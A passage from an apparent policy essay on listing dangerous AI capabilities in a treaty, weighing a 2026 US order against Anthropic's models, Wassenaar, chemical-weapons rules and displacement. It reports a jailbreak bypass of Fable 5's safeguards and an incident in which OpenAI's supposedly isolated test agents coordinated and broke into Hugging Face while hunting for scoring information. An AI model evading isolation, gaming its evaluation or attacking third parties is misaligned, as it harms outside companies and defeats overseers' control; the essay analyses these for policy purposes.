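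The government gave several reasons. In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not meet the bar Mythos had set. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, said publicly that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after its chief executive refused. Anthropic called the bypass narrow, but Sacks thought any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) sets out Sacks's account and cites a report that the White House suspected a group linked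 to China of having used Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass.

These reasons easily support a precautionary case for the order. Only Fable's safeguards stood between the public and the strongest hacking model in existence, someone had got past one of them, and nobody could be sure how far the next person would get. If officials had waited for proof of the danger, they might not have had it until someone attacked a bank.

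Critics disputed the facts. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's method had led Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried on the same task could also write that code, including older and much weaker ones. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's findings, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Her view carries some weight, although Anthropic showed her the findings.

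Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 80 security professionals had signed by 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June. They wrote that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that coders and security teams needed AI to find flaws before adversaries did. They asked for rules based on scientific evidence, with restrictions no wider than public safety required. SC Media also quotes two critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, objected that some signatories now played down hacking abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security company, thought the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

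There is a tension in the letter. If a dozen other models could do what Fable did, the order did little to stop attackers, but it also did little harm to defenders, who could switch to those models too. Entry A would cover the capability in every model, so it would do more to stop attackers who obeyed it but would leave defenders with no substitute.

The government began to ease the controls on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the organisations as US bodies that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable, which had stayed offline, returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to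 look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on standards for releasing models. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the government kept the right to reimpose the controls and set no criteria for doing so.

### Did the shutdown harm defenders?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of harm to defenders from those 18 days, such as a count of break-ins that succeeded or flaws that stayed open because Fable or Mythos was unavailable. Axios described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" but gave no figures. In June, Defense One (2026) relayed a report that the National Security Agency's red teams, which attack the government's own systems to test them, had lost access to Mythos. That loss is serious, but measuring the harm would also require knowing what the teams failed to find.

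The lack of measured harm is weak evidence that a listing would be harmless. Fable had been public for only three days before the shutdown, too short a time for many companies to depend on it. Stamos called this lucky and said there would have been serious failures around the world if the government had withdrawn Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that businesses already relied on. Defenders could still use Opus 4.8 and its competitors in June. Any harm would also be hard to trace to the shutdown.

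One problem for programmers continued after the order ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic did not say how many more. Some users complained within days that Fable had become worse at their work, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A treaty that pressed developers to add wide safety margins could cause the same problem for every programmer without banning anything programmers want to do.

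The case is an imperfect guide to a treaty in other ways. One state issued the order without a vote by any other, and the order named two products of one company. It contained no definition that would tell other developers whether their own models were covered. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the capability was unique to these models and whether the Commerce Department had tested all models against the same standard. The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving it or its source code, was not an export.

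A schedule should avoid some of this, because the parties would debate a definition and give notice, and defenders would have time to prepare. But the case shows a gap in Entry A, which bans any model that "shows" the capability in a test. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable might pass if inspectors test it with its safeguards on, but testing it with them off is in effect testing Mythos, and a product that hundreds of millions of people use could then fail because of something it normally refuses to do. The treaty would have to specify which of these tests counts.

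### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

States have tried before to control hacking tools through a shared list. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and control their export under their own laws. Its lists work much like a treaty's schedule, though the arrangement is not a treaty. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that spied on dissidents, the members added controls connected with "intrusion software".

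The members defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also do at least one of two things: extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, so a researcher could still send a colleague a virus sample.

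The word "technology" caused much of the trouble, because in export law it includes technical information. A researcher in Germany who tells an American manufacturer how someone could exploit a flaw in its program might be exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Researchers feared that they would need a licence to report a flaw, and that the flaw would stay unfixed while they waited. They also objected that the definition described techniques rather than purposes. Security products and urgent software repairs can also alter the path of a running program.

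These objections became much louder in 2015, when the US government published a draft rule to put the controls into effect. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders all the time. The same year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of handling the export rules. Researchers at the contest win prizes for showing flaws that manufacturers then repair. The withdrawal was a documented effect, whereas most of the harm that researchers described was still a forecast. The United States did not adopt the draft and went back to the other members to renegotiate the controls.

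In December 2017 the members agreed to exemptions. The control on technology no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure", which covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them, or to "cyber incident response", which means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. Software that only provides updates authorised by the system's owner is also exempt. Moussouris, the critic of the June 2026 order, was a technical expert on the American delegation that negotiated these changes.

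The exemptions cover people who share information to get a flaw fixed, but not the tools themselves, so a company that exports a system for generating intrusion software may still need a licence. An AI model built only to write attacks might already fall under that control. A general-purpose model probably would not, because it was not "specially designed" to write them.

The critics of Entry A are right that diplomats can restrict defensive work by accident and take four years to fix the mistake, as happened under Wassenaar. But Wassenaar also shows that a list can be corrected without being abandoned. Copying its 2017 exemption would not be enough for Entry A, however, because Wassenaar's members control exports, while Entry A forbids people to have the system at all. Even if a hospital were allowed to report what a banned system finds, it still could not run one.

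### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face strengthened the case for restriction. OpenAI's agents carried it out while the company was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

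METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

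A supporter of Entry A can cite this incident as strong evidence. The capability caused a break-in at a real company, so the target risk is no longer hypothetical. The attack involved hundreds of agents at once, and that scale is what makes people fear for hospitals and power companies. The operator, OpenAI, was one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, and it took a week to recognise its own agents' work. If OpenAI could not keep such a system under control during a test, a small security firm might do worse.

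However, the known damage fell far short of the mass break-ins that Entry A is meant to prevent. Entry A also might not have prevented this accident, because it requires developers to test new models for the capability, and the accident happened in such a test. A ban would reduce the number of powerful hacking systems in regular use, but someone would still have to run each new model to find out whether it had the capability. Rules for safe testing would address the danger of those runs more directly.

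Many companies drew a different lesson from the summer's incidents. In August, more than 100 technology and financial firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking for urgent work to defend against AI-enabled hacking and fix existing weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*, 2026). Some signatories sell the AI that this work would use, so they had a commercial interest in asking for it. The request is also reasonable if attackers already have similar tools.

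If the treaty body applies Steel's consistency requirement and accepts only documented incidents, opponents of the listing have little evidence to weigh against the July break-in, since nobody has documented an attack that the June shutdown made possible. They can cite documented repairs, including the 629 counted by Anthropic, but they would still need to show how serious those flaws were and how many would have been found anyway with tools that Entry A leaves legal.

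### Access for vetted defenders

An obvious remedy is to ban the capability in general but let approved defenders use it. Anthropic had been running a private version of this since April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave an early model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations and withheld it from everyone else. Around 40 organisations had access at first, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had it by June, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

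Vetted access also protects people outside the organisations that have it. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital that isn't part of Glasswing gets the repair too. The same is true of repairs to open-source projects, whose code is used in many products. A few hundred well-chosen organisations could in principle check most of the software that the world shares. But they could not check the software a hospital wrote for itself or how it has connected its machines, and large organisations are more likely to get access than small ones.

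Outsiders can also get around access restrictions. In April, unauthorised outsiders reached Mythos using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. Every additional approved organisation is another place where this could happen, so giving more defenders access makes it harder to keep attackers out. Vetting would not have stopped the July break-in, because it checks people's intentions and OpenAI had no wish to attack Hugging Face.

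Whoever controls the list of approved defenders also has power over everyone on it. Lutnick's annex of 26 June restored access for some US organisations, but foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting when the controls ended four days later. Peter Swire, a scholar of privacy and cybersecurity law, told Scientific American that leaving allies' critical infrastructure exposed harms the United States' own security. A treaty could handle this better than a national order by giving every party the right to approve defenders under common rules. It would then have to deal with a party that approved its own intelligence service as a "defender".

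### What the Chemical Weapons Convention allows

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a similar exemption since 1997. Gas masks, detectors and antidotes are hard to develop without some of the poison they protect against, so the convention permits work for "protective purposes". The exemption covers even the chemicals in Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents such as sarin.

The limits are strict. A state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in types and quantities that those purposes justify. It may never hold more than one tonne in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Most production has to take place in a single small-scale facility that the government has approved, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Governments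 declare these facilities, and international inspectors visit them. States may transfer the chemicals only to other parties to the treaty, which may not pass them on.

These limits work partly because defence needs much less of a chemical than attack does. A laboratory can test a mask filter with grams of nerve agent, while an army would need many tonnes to use it in a war. A state can therefore do most of the protective work it wants under the limit without building a useful arsenal. Inspectors can measure the contents of tanks and check them against the records.

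With AI hacking systems, defenders need to do more searching than attackers. A defender has to search all of its software and repair every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one flaw. A treaty that capped how much anyone could search would therefore hurt defenders first. A low cap would leave most of a bank's software unchecked but might still let an attacker find a way in.

Quantity also means less when people can copy the item. A laboratory can't copy a tonne of a chemical, and it uses some up in each test. An organisation that holds a model's weights can copy them almost for free, and running the model doesn't use them up. A thief can also copy them and leave the original in place. An inspector who counted one copy in an approved facility would learn nothing about copies elsewhere.

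A treaty could limit the number of agents running at once, or the computing power available to them, which are closer equivalents to the size of a reaction vessel. Such a limit might have made the July break-in smaller. But it would also stop defenders from using hundreds of agents to check a bank's code, so it would mainly help reduce the damage from accidents.

Other parts of the chemical model transfer better. Approved facilities could host the systems and let defenders use them remotely, without ever handing over the weights. Inspectors could read the facilities' logs. The rule against passing the chemicals on has a close equivalent in a ban on sharing access. The requirement to justify each use could become a requirement that the owner of the target software has agreed to the test. An amended Entry A might read:

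> **Entry A with a protective exemption (invented).** AI systems that find and exploit software flaws without human help, except systems that run in an approved and inspected facility, against software whose owner has consented, in order to repair it.

Under this version, a hospital could ask an approved facility to test its software and would not need its own licence. It would still have to find the money, wait its turn, and trust the facility with a list of its weaknesses. The hospital could easily consent to tests of software it owns, but consent would be harder to get for open-source code with hundreds of contributors, so the treaty would need a rule for such code. The facilities would be attractive targets for spies and thieves because each would hold the banned systems and details of many unrepaired flaws.

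## Would listing move development elsewhere?

If a security company cannot get a place in an approved facility under the amended Entry A, it may open an office in a country outside the treaty. This is called displacement, when a restricted activity moves to places, actors or methods that the restriction does not cover. Almost every ban causes some displacement, which usually only makes the ban less useful than its supporters hoped. A listing increases total risk only if the risk added by the work that moves exceeds the risk removed by the work that stops. If half the work stops and half moves, the half that moves must become more than twice as dangerous as it was for total risk to rise.

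Work on a listed AI capability could move to states outside the treaty, to secret programmes, to models that anyone can download, or to techniques the listing does not cover. Developers might also hurry to finish before the listing takes effect.

### States outside the treaty

If a state outside the treaty would have built the same system on the same date anyway, the listing did not cause the system to be built, although it failed to stop it. The listing makes things worse if engineers and customers move to that state and speed up its work, or if a careful country loses its lead to a careless one.

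*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses made-up numbers to describe a race between two countries to build superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if our country gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Entry B would raise the risk from 50% to 60% if it stopped only our country but cut it to 10% if it stopped both, so whether it helps depends on who joins the treaty.

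On these numbers, each country also has a reason to hold back if it expects the other to, since rushing alone would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. But this only deters a government that believes in the danger. Carlsmith accepts that a government that doesn't believe in it may rush regardless of what its rival does.

Few states could take over the most expensive work. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. It gives no source, but the research organisation Epoch AI published the same American and Chinese shares in 2025. Those shares are rough, because Epoch's dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. If they are about right, a treaty that included both the United States and China would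 cover around 90% of capacity, and one that included neither would cover at most 10%. Entry A is easier to escape than these figures suggest, because running an existing hacking model takes far less computing power than training a new one.

American controls on chip exports give some idea of what happens when a large country cannot freely buy computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers have continued to train new models. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the original limits. Smuggling also helped Chinese developers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle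 estimate of 140,000.

But the controls seem to have held Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. In its report on V3.2 a year later, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had trained with less computation. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Nobody knows how big the gap would have been without the controls. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to use chips more efficiently and to buy from Huawei, which may weaken future controls. Still, this evidence does not support the claim that restriction makes outsiders faster overall.

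### Secret programmes

A government could also vote for a listing and then secretly keep developing the listed capability. Carlsmith draws a parallel with the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention but ran a huge biological weapons programme for years across many facilities.

A secret AI project would plausibly be more dangerous than an open one, because its developers could not invite outside evaluators and would have good reason to hide an accident like the one at Hugging Face. But the project would increase total risk only if it reached the listed capability, which depends on how much computing power its developers could hide.

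Hidden computing power becomes more useful over time because algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Suppose the leading developers stop completely, while a secret project has a fraction *f* of their computing power and algorithms keep improving at the old rate. If the halving time is *h* months, the project catches up after *h* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

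| Secret project's share of the leaders' computing power | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

The real delay could be longer, because researchers need many chips to test new algorithms and a secret project would have few. It could also be shorter if AI systems did the research, which Entry B forbids. A state that cheated would keep this advantage over states that obeyed, so states have more to gain from cheating on Entry B than on most other bans.

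Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could police computing power well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. The coalition could also tighten its limits on computation as algorithms improved. He is much less hopeful about decades-long bans, and he finds the surveillance needed to rule out all secret research "extremely scary in itself".

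Environmental inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported from air samples that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys the ozone layer, had been rising since 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air samples can't detect a new algorithm, although a large data centre's heat and power use may reveal it.

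Inspections could help developers who break the treaty. To approve a new model, an international body might need to examine the methods behind it, and some of its staff might work for a rival government. Carlsmith worries that these methods would reach secret projects and shorten the time a pause could last. The body could avoid this by approving nothing, but then there would be no safe way to end the pause.

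### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest part of Entry A to enforce because the treaty body cannot recall copies once a developer publishes the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs, block suspicious requests and close accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can secretly retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

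Open models are only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. A general benchmark is only a rough guide to hacking ability, so the gap for Entry A could be longer or shorter.

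Treaty bodies can easily take longer to act than the lag between closed and downloadable models. Under CITES, a trade ban takes 240 to 420 days to go into effect, according to ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*. If the parties to an AI treaty waited until a closed model showed a capability and then took as long as CITES, people could probably download a model with that capability before the listing applied. To prevent this, the parties would have to vote earlier, on weaker evidence. A short lag therefore strengthens the case for listing a capability as a precaution rather than after it has spread.

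A late listing would increase the risk if it drove people from monitored services to unmonitored copies, and those people then caused more accidents or attacks than the ban prevented. Small security firms might switch if they thought nobody would catch them, but a criminal who wants no logs will prefer a downloaded model with or without the treaty. But the listing would forbid developers in member states to publish stronger models, and it could slow developers elsewhere who learn from the outputs of closed models. These effects would help most if few of the good open models came from non-members.

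### Techniques that the entry does not cover

Drug laws usually name substances one at a time, and manufacturers respond by changing the molecule. In March 2011 the United States put five synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that imitate the effects of cannabis, under temporary control. Manufacturers switched to others, including XLR-11. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later described 16 cases of sudden kidney injury in six states in 2012 among people who had used synthetic cannabinoids, and laboratories found XLR-11 in several samples. The replacement may have been more harmful than the drugs it replaced, although 16 cases are too few to show that control increased the total harm.

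Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018) did a larger study of the painkiller hydrocodone, which the United States moved to a stricter schedule in October 2014. They collected data from 31 illegal online drug markets between October 2013 and July 2016, and compared sales with the trend before the change. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by American sellers on these markets. The researchers estimated that the share would have been 6.7% without the change. They found no similar rise for other prescription drugs, and saw buyers moving towards stronger opioids such as fentanyl.

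These markets were a small part of the drug trade, so this finding alone doesn't show that the restriction backfired. Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton (2016) found that pharmacies filled 26.3 million fewer prescriptions for hydrocodone products in the year after the change, a drop of 22%. Neither study measured whether more or fewer people died as a result. Showing that the listing raised total risk would require comparing the deaths from stronger illegal drugs with the deaths that fewer prescriptions prevented.

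Broader entries are harder to get around. In February 2018 the United States temporarily banned substances related to fentanyl as a class, including ones nobody had made yet. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that police encounters with these substances had fallen about 90%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. Ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal, continued to kill tens of thousands of people a year. Another family of strong opioids, the nitazenes, also began to appear in 2019. Class bans can stop people from making small changes to a molecule, but people can still switch to a different one.

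Wildlife traders also substitute one species for another. As Asian pangolins became scarce, traders supplied Chinese medicine with scales from African pangolins instead. *Trading Animal Lives* attributes this shift to overhunting rather than a ban, but argues that a ban would have the same effect unless it also covered likely substitutes.

Entries A and B resemble class bans because they name what a system can do, so changing the training method would not take a hacking system outside Entry A. Companies would probably look for gaps at the edges of the definitions instead. For example, one system could find flaws and a second could write the attacks, with an employee clicking "continue" between them. Unread approvals could defeat Entry B in a similar way. These substitutes would be about as dangerous as the listed system, so they would make the listing pointless but not harmful. The listing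 could become harmful if companies split up their systems in ways that made them harder to test.

A treaty could try to close every gap by banning all advanced AI systems except those on an approved list. Researchers have considered the same idea, called reverse listing, for the wildlife trade. It would protect newly discovered species immediately, but the University of Oxford's *Would a whitelist work better to regulate the world's wildlife trade?* reports that it is unlikely to be a better solution overall. For AI, it would also bring back the strong form's burden of proof, which there may be no agreed way to meet.

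### The rush before an entry takes effect

A proposal to list something gives people who want to use it a reason to do so soon. *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?* (Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2007) looked at species that CITES was moving to the appendix that bans commercial trade, and found that legal imports could surge between the proposal and the ban. According to a summary of the study, *Wildlife trade bans can increase trading* (2007), researchers still needed fieldwork to learn how such surges affected wild populations.

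Economists led by Hugo Mialon later compared all 41 mammals and 20 reptiles that received a CITES ban between 1979 and 2018 with thousands of species that did not (Clark 2022, *International trade bans on endangered species tend to help mammals*). A ban reduced a mammal's probability of being endangered or worse by up to 17%, but increased a reptile's by up to 42.6%. Legal trade had jumped before the bans on reptiles but not before those on mammals, perhaps because a tortoise is easier to catch and ship than a gazelle.

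This is the best evidence that a listing can do more harm than good, but it has weaknesses. The study covered only 20 reptiles, and the economists had no historical data on other conservation measures. Trade that rises before a restriction may also be the reason for the restriction, not a reaction to it. *International wildlife trade quotas are characterized by high compliance and coverage* examined 69 series of national quotas and found that trade had climbed steadily for years before the quotas began. A rush in the last few months would look different, so researchers need to check when the trade rose.

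In 2023, Chinese technology companies behaved like the reptile traders. The Financial Times reported in August that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American export controls, which followed in October.

Developers who expected Entry A could publish a model's weights before the deadline. Nobody can undo that, so it is more like selling the last tortoises than stockpiling chips. The rush would raise total risk only if developers published a model they would otherwise have withheld, or published one so much earlier than planned that defenders had no time to prepare. Developers who expected Entry B might skip safety tests to get one more generation of models out of an automated research system before the deadline.

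The researchers who found the surges want governments to act sooner, which is awkward for critics who use the wildlife evidence against precaution. Mialon recommends banning trade when a species is near threatened, before it is critically endangered, and Rivalan wanted CITES to work faster. An AI treaty could also freeze publication of the weights on the day somebody proposed an entry and lift the freeze if the vote failed. The thirty-day emergency changes in the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It are similar, but they would not cover a year-long review.

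### Bringing outsiders in

A treaty could limit displacement by leaving fewer places for the work to go. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer, did this partly by restricting trade. Its members had to stop importing the original controlled gases from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, so a country that stayed outside lost customers and suppliers. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. But the protocol also gave poorer countries extra time and a fund to pay for the change, so trade limits alone do not explain its success.

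AI treaty members could similarly refuse to sell chips to non-members or buy AI services from them. This would work well against a small state that hoped to attract foreign AI companies, but not against the United States, which has most of the computing power and a large domestic market. China could probably also carry on with its own chips, though more slowly. Customs officers can stop a shipment of gas or chips, but they have little chance of finding a downloaded model. Trade limits would therefore be most useful for slowing expensive training and least useful for enforcing Entry A against existing models.

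Few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so governments can control the supply to limit computing power in non-member states and make large secret projects harder. They can do much less about a model that already runs on hardware people own.

Treaty membership is not enough without enforcement. Rhinoceroses went on the strictest CITES appendix in 1977, but *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures on conservation* says that Africa's black rhinos began to recover only after four Asian countries, under pressure from the United States, agreed in 1993 to outlaw their domestic markets. Poaching rose again from 2007. In countries that enforce CITES strictly, populations of listed species were 22% higher six to ten years after listing and 66% higher after 20 years, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's summary of a study by Heid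 and Márquez-Ramos (2023).

Stricter enforcement also creates risks. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint could concentrate power, for example if one country used its military strength to stop everyone else or if governments merged AI development into a single project. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, that clumsy restrictions could provoke a backlash, and that progress could build up during a pause and then reach an unprepared world. He still supports trying to restrain AI when safety requires it, because he thinks even a few extra years for safety research would be valuable. But he wants supporters of restraint to admit that a particular restriction might do more harm than good.

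Some development will move elsewhere whatever the treaty says. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, uses the term "reactive" risks for dangers that arise when people respond to regulation, such as by getting around it or turning against it. It recommends that governments try to prevent these reactions and also prepare to live with them. For Entry A, this could mean paying volunteers to repair open-source software faster, so that an attacker with a downloaded model finds fewer flaws to exploit. A secret project that breaks Entry B is harder to prepare for, because its AI systems could improve too quickly for anyone outside to respond. Parties could at least agree in advance on what evidence would show cheating and how they would respond to it.

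## What benefits would listing delay or destroy?

A listing that every state obeyed would cause no displacement, but it would withhold the capability's benefits from everyone. Sunstein argues that people tend to overlook such missed gains. The size of the loss depends on which benefits need the listed capability and on whether the listing delays them or prevents them entirely.

### The lost-benefits argument

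Castro and McLaughlin (2019), in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, want governments to assume that a new technology is beneficial and to deal with particular harms as they appear. They mainly compare AI with genetically modified crops, which some countries banned despite near-unanimous scientific agreement that the crops were safe. They argue that the bans raised food prices and turned forest into farmland, and cite research suggesting that earlier approval in Africa could have prevented thousands of deaths from malnourishment. They expect precautionary AI rules to cause similar losses. ITIF, the think tank that published the report, lists ten harms in its announcement, most of them economic, such as slower development, higher prices and fewer options for consumers.

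Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, puts more weight on lives lost to delay. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he treats the issue as a choice of legal default between the strong form of precaution and letting people innovate until somebody shows harm. In an earlier article in *Communications of the ACM*, he and Andrea O'Sullivan claimed that slow approval of misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers, had led to up to 15,000 deaths in the United States. They also cited a model from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars causes 15,500 extra deaths and a 25% delay causes 112,400.

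Estimates like these are accurate only if their assumption about what causes the delay is right. Arizona let companies test driverless cars with few restrictions from 2015, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public there until October 2020. Engineers needed those years whatever the regulators did, so an estimate of the delay caused by a listing should count only the extra time the listing adds.

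The legal scholar John McGinnis argues in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that advanced AI could help governments foresee dangers from other new technologies, acting as "a fire alarm". If he is right, restricting AI could make other catastrophes more likely.

Castro and McLaughlin accept precaution for nuclear power because a mistake could be catastrophic, and Thierer and O'Sullivan say that existential threats may need controls. These exceptions to their criticism of precaution matter here because Entry A and Entry B both target possible catastrophes. Castro and McLaughlin would probably still have opposed both entries in 2019, when they called Elon Musk's warnings about AI nonsense. The break-in at Hugging Face makes it much harder to dismiss AI that escapes its operators' control as fiction, though it does not show that Musk was right about the end of civilisation.

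### Late benefits and lost lives

Suppose a treatment would prevent 100,000 deaths a year and a listing delays it by two years. About 200,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived, and repealing the listing later would not help them. Under a permanent ban, another 100,000 people would die every year.

Suppose instead that the listing delays a cheaper way of writing software. Most of its users are still alive two years later, so they lose two years of savings and then get the benefit. The economy might catch up if engineers used the wait to improve the product. Only the first delay harms people who can never be compensated. A listing can therefore cause irreversible harm even if the parties can repeal it, which complicates any claim that waiting keeps options open.

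### Which benefits need a listed capability?

Driverless cars, Thierer and O'Sullivan's main example, now have a measured safety record. In 2025, researchers at Waymo reported that its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing a serious injury than estimated for human drivers in the same cities, based on the first 56.7 million miles the cars drove without a human driver. Such crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%. Neither entry would restrict these cars, because they don't do hacking or AI research.

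The same is true of much medical AI. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual system, in which two radiologists read each scan. According to the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings in the two years after screening, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI support was at least about as good as the usual system. An earlier report found that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

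Another example is rentosertib, a drug that the company Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a fatal lung disease. In a 2025 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The drug still needs larger trials.

General-purpose models are a harder case. In a 2025 study of 39,849 patient visits, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, worked with OpenAI to test an assistant that checked clinicians' decisions during the visit. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant, although their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. Checking clinicians' decisions requires no hacking ability, but under Entry A the clinics could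 not use any newer model that could also break into software.

The clinics could keep the older model. The study's assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the clinics would lose only the improvements since then. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends regulating specific applications of such models instead of writing general rules for all of them. Entry A could move in that direction by allowing a model whose developer had removed its hacking ability, if inspectors could reliably check this. Otherwise, its main direct harm is the loss of cyber defence.

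There is less public evidence about the benefits of the systems that Entry B would ban. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, repeatedly rewrites and tests code to find better algorithms. Google said one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources and another cut Gemini's training time by 1%. People chose the problems and supplied the tests, so AlphaEvolve would probably stay legal.

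In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI came closer to Entry B with a system that proposed its own machine learning ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Sakana submitted three of the papers to a conference workshop, and reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance. This was a milestone in automation but had little practical value. AI systems are much stronger now, and companies could still direct them in research under Entry B.

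The larger harm from Entry B would be indirect. If undirected AI research would have doubled the pace of progress, a three-year listing would leave every field that uses AI with three years' worth of progress instead of six. But patients would not necessarily wait three years longer for each new drug. Insilico says rentosertib took about 18 months to go from a biological target to a candidate molecule, and human trials have already taken longer than that. Better AI may choose better molecules, but a trial that needs a year of follow-up would still take at least a year.

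### Jones's model of growth and extinction

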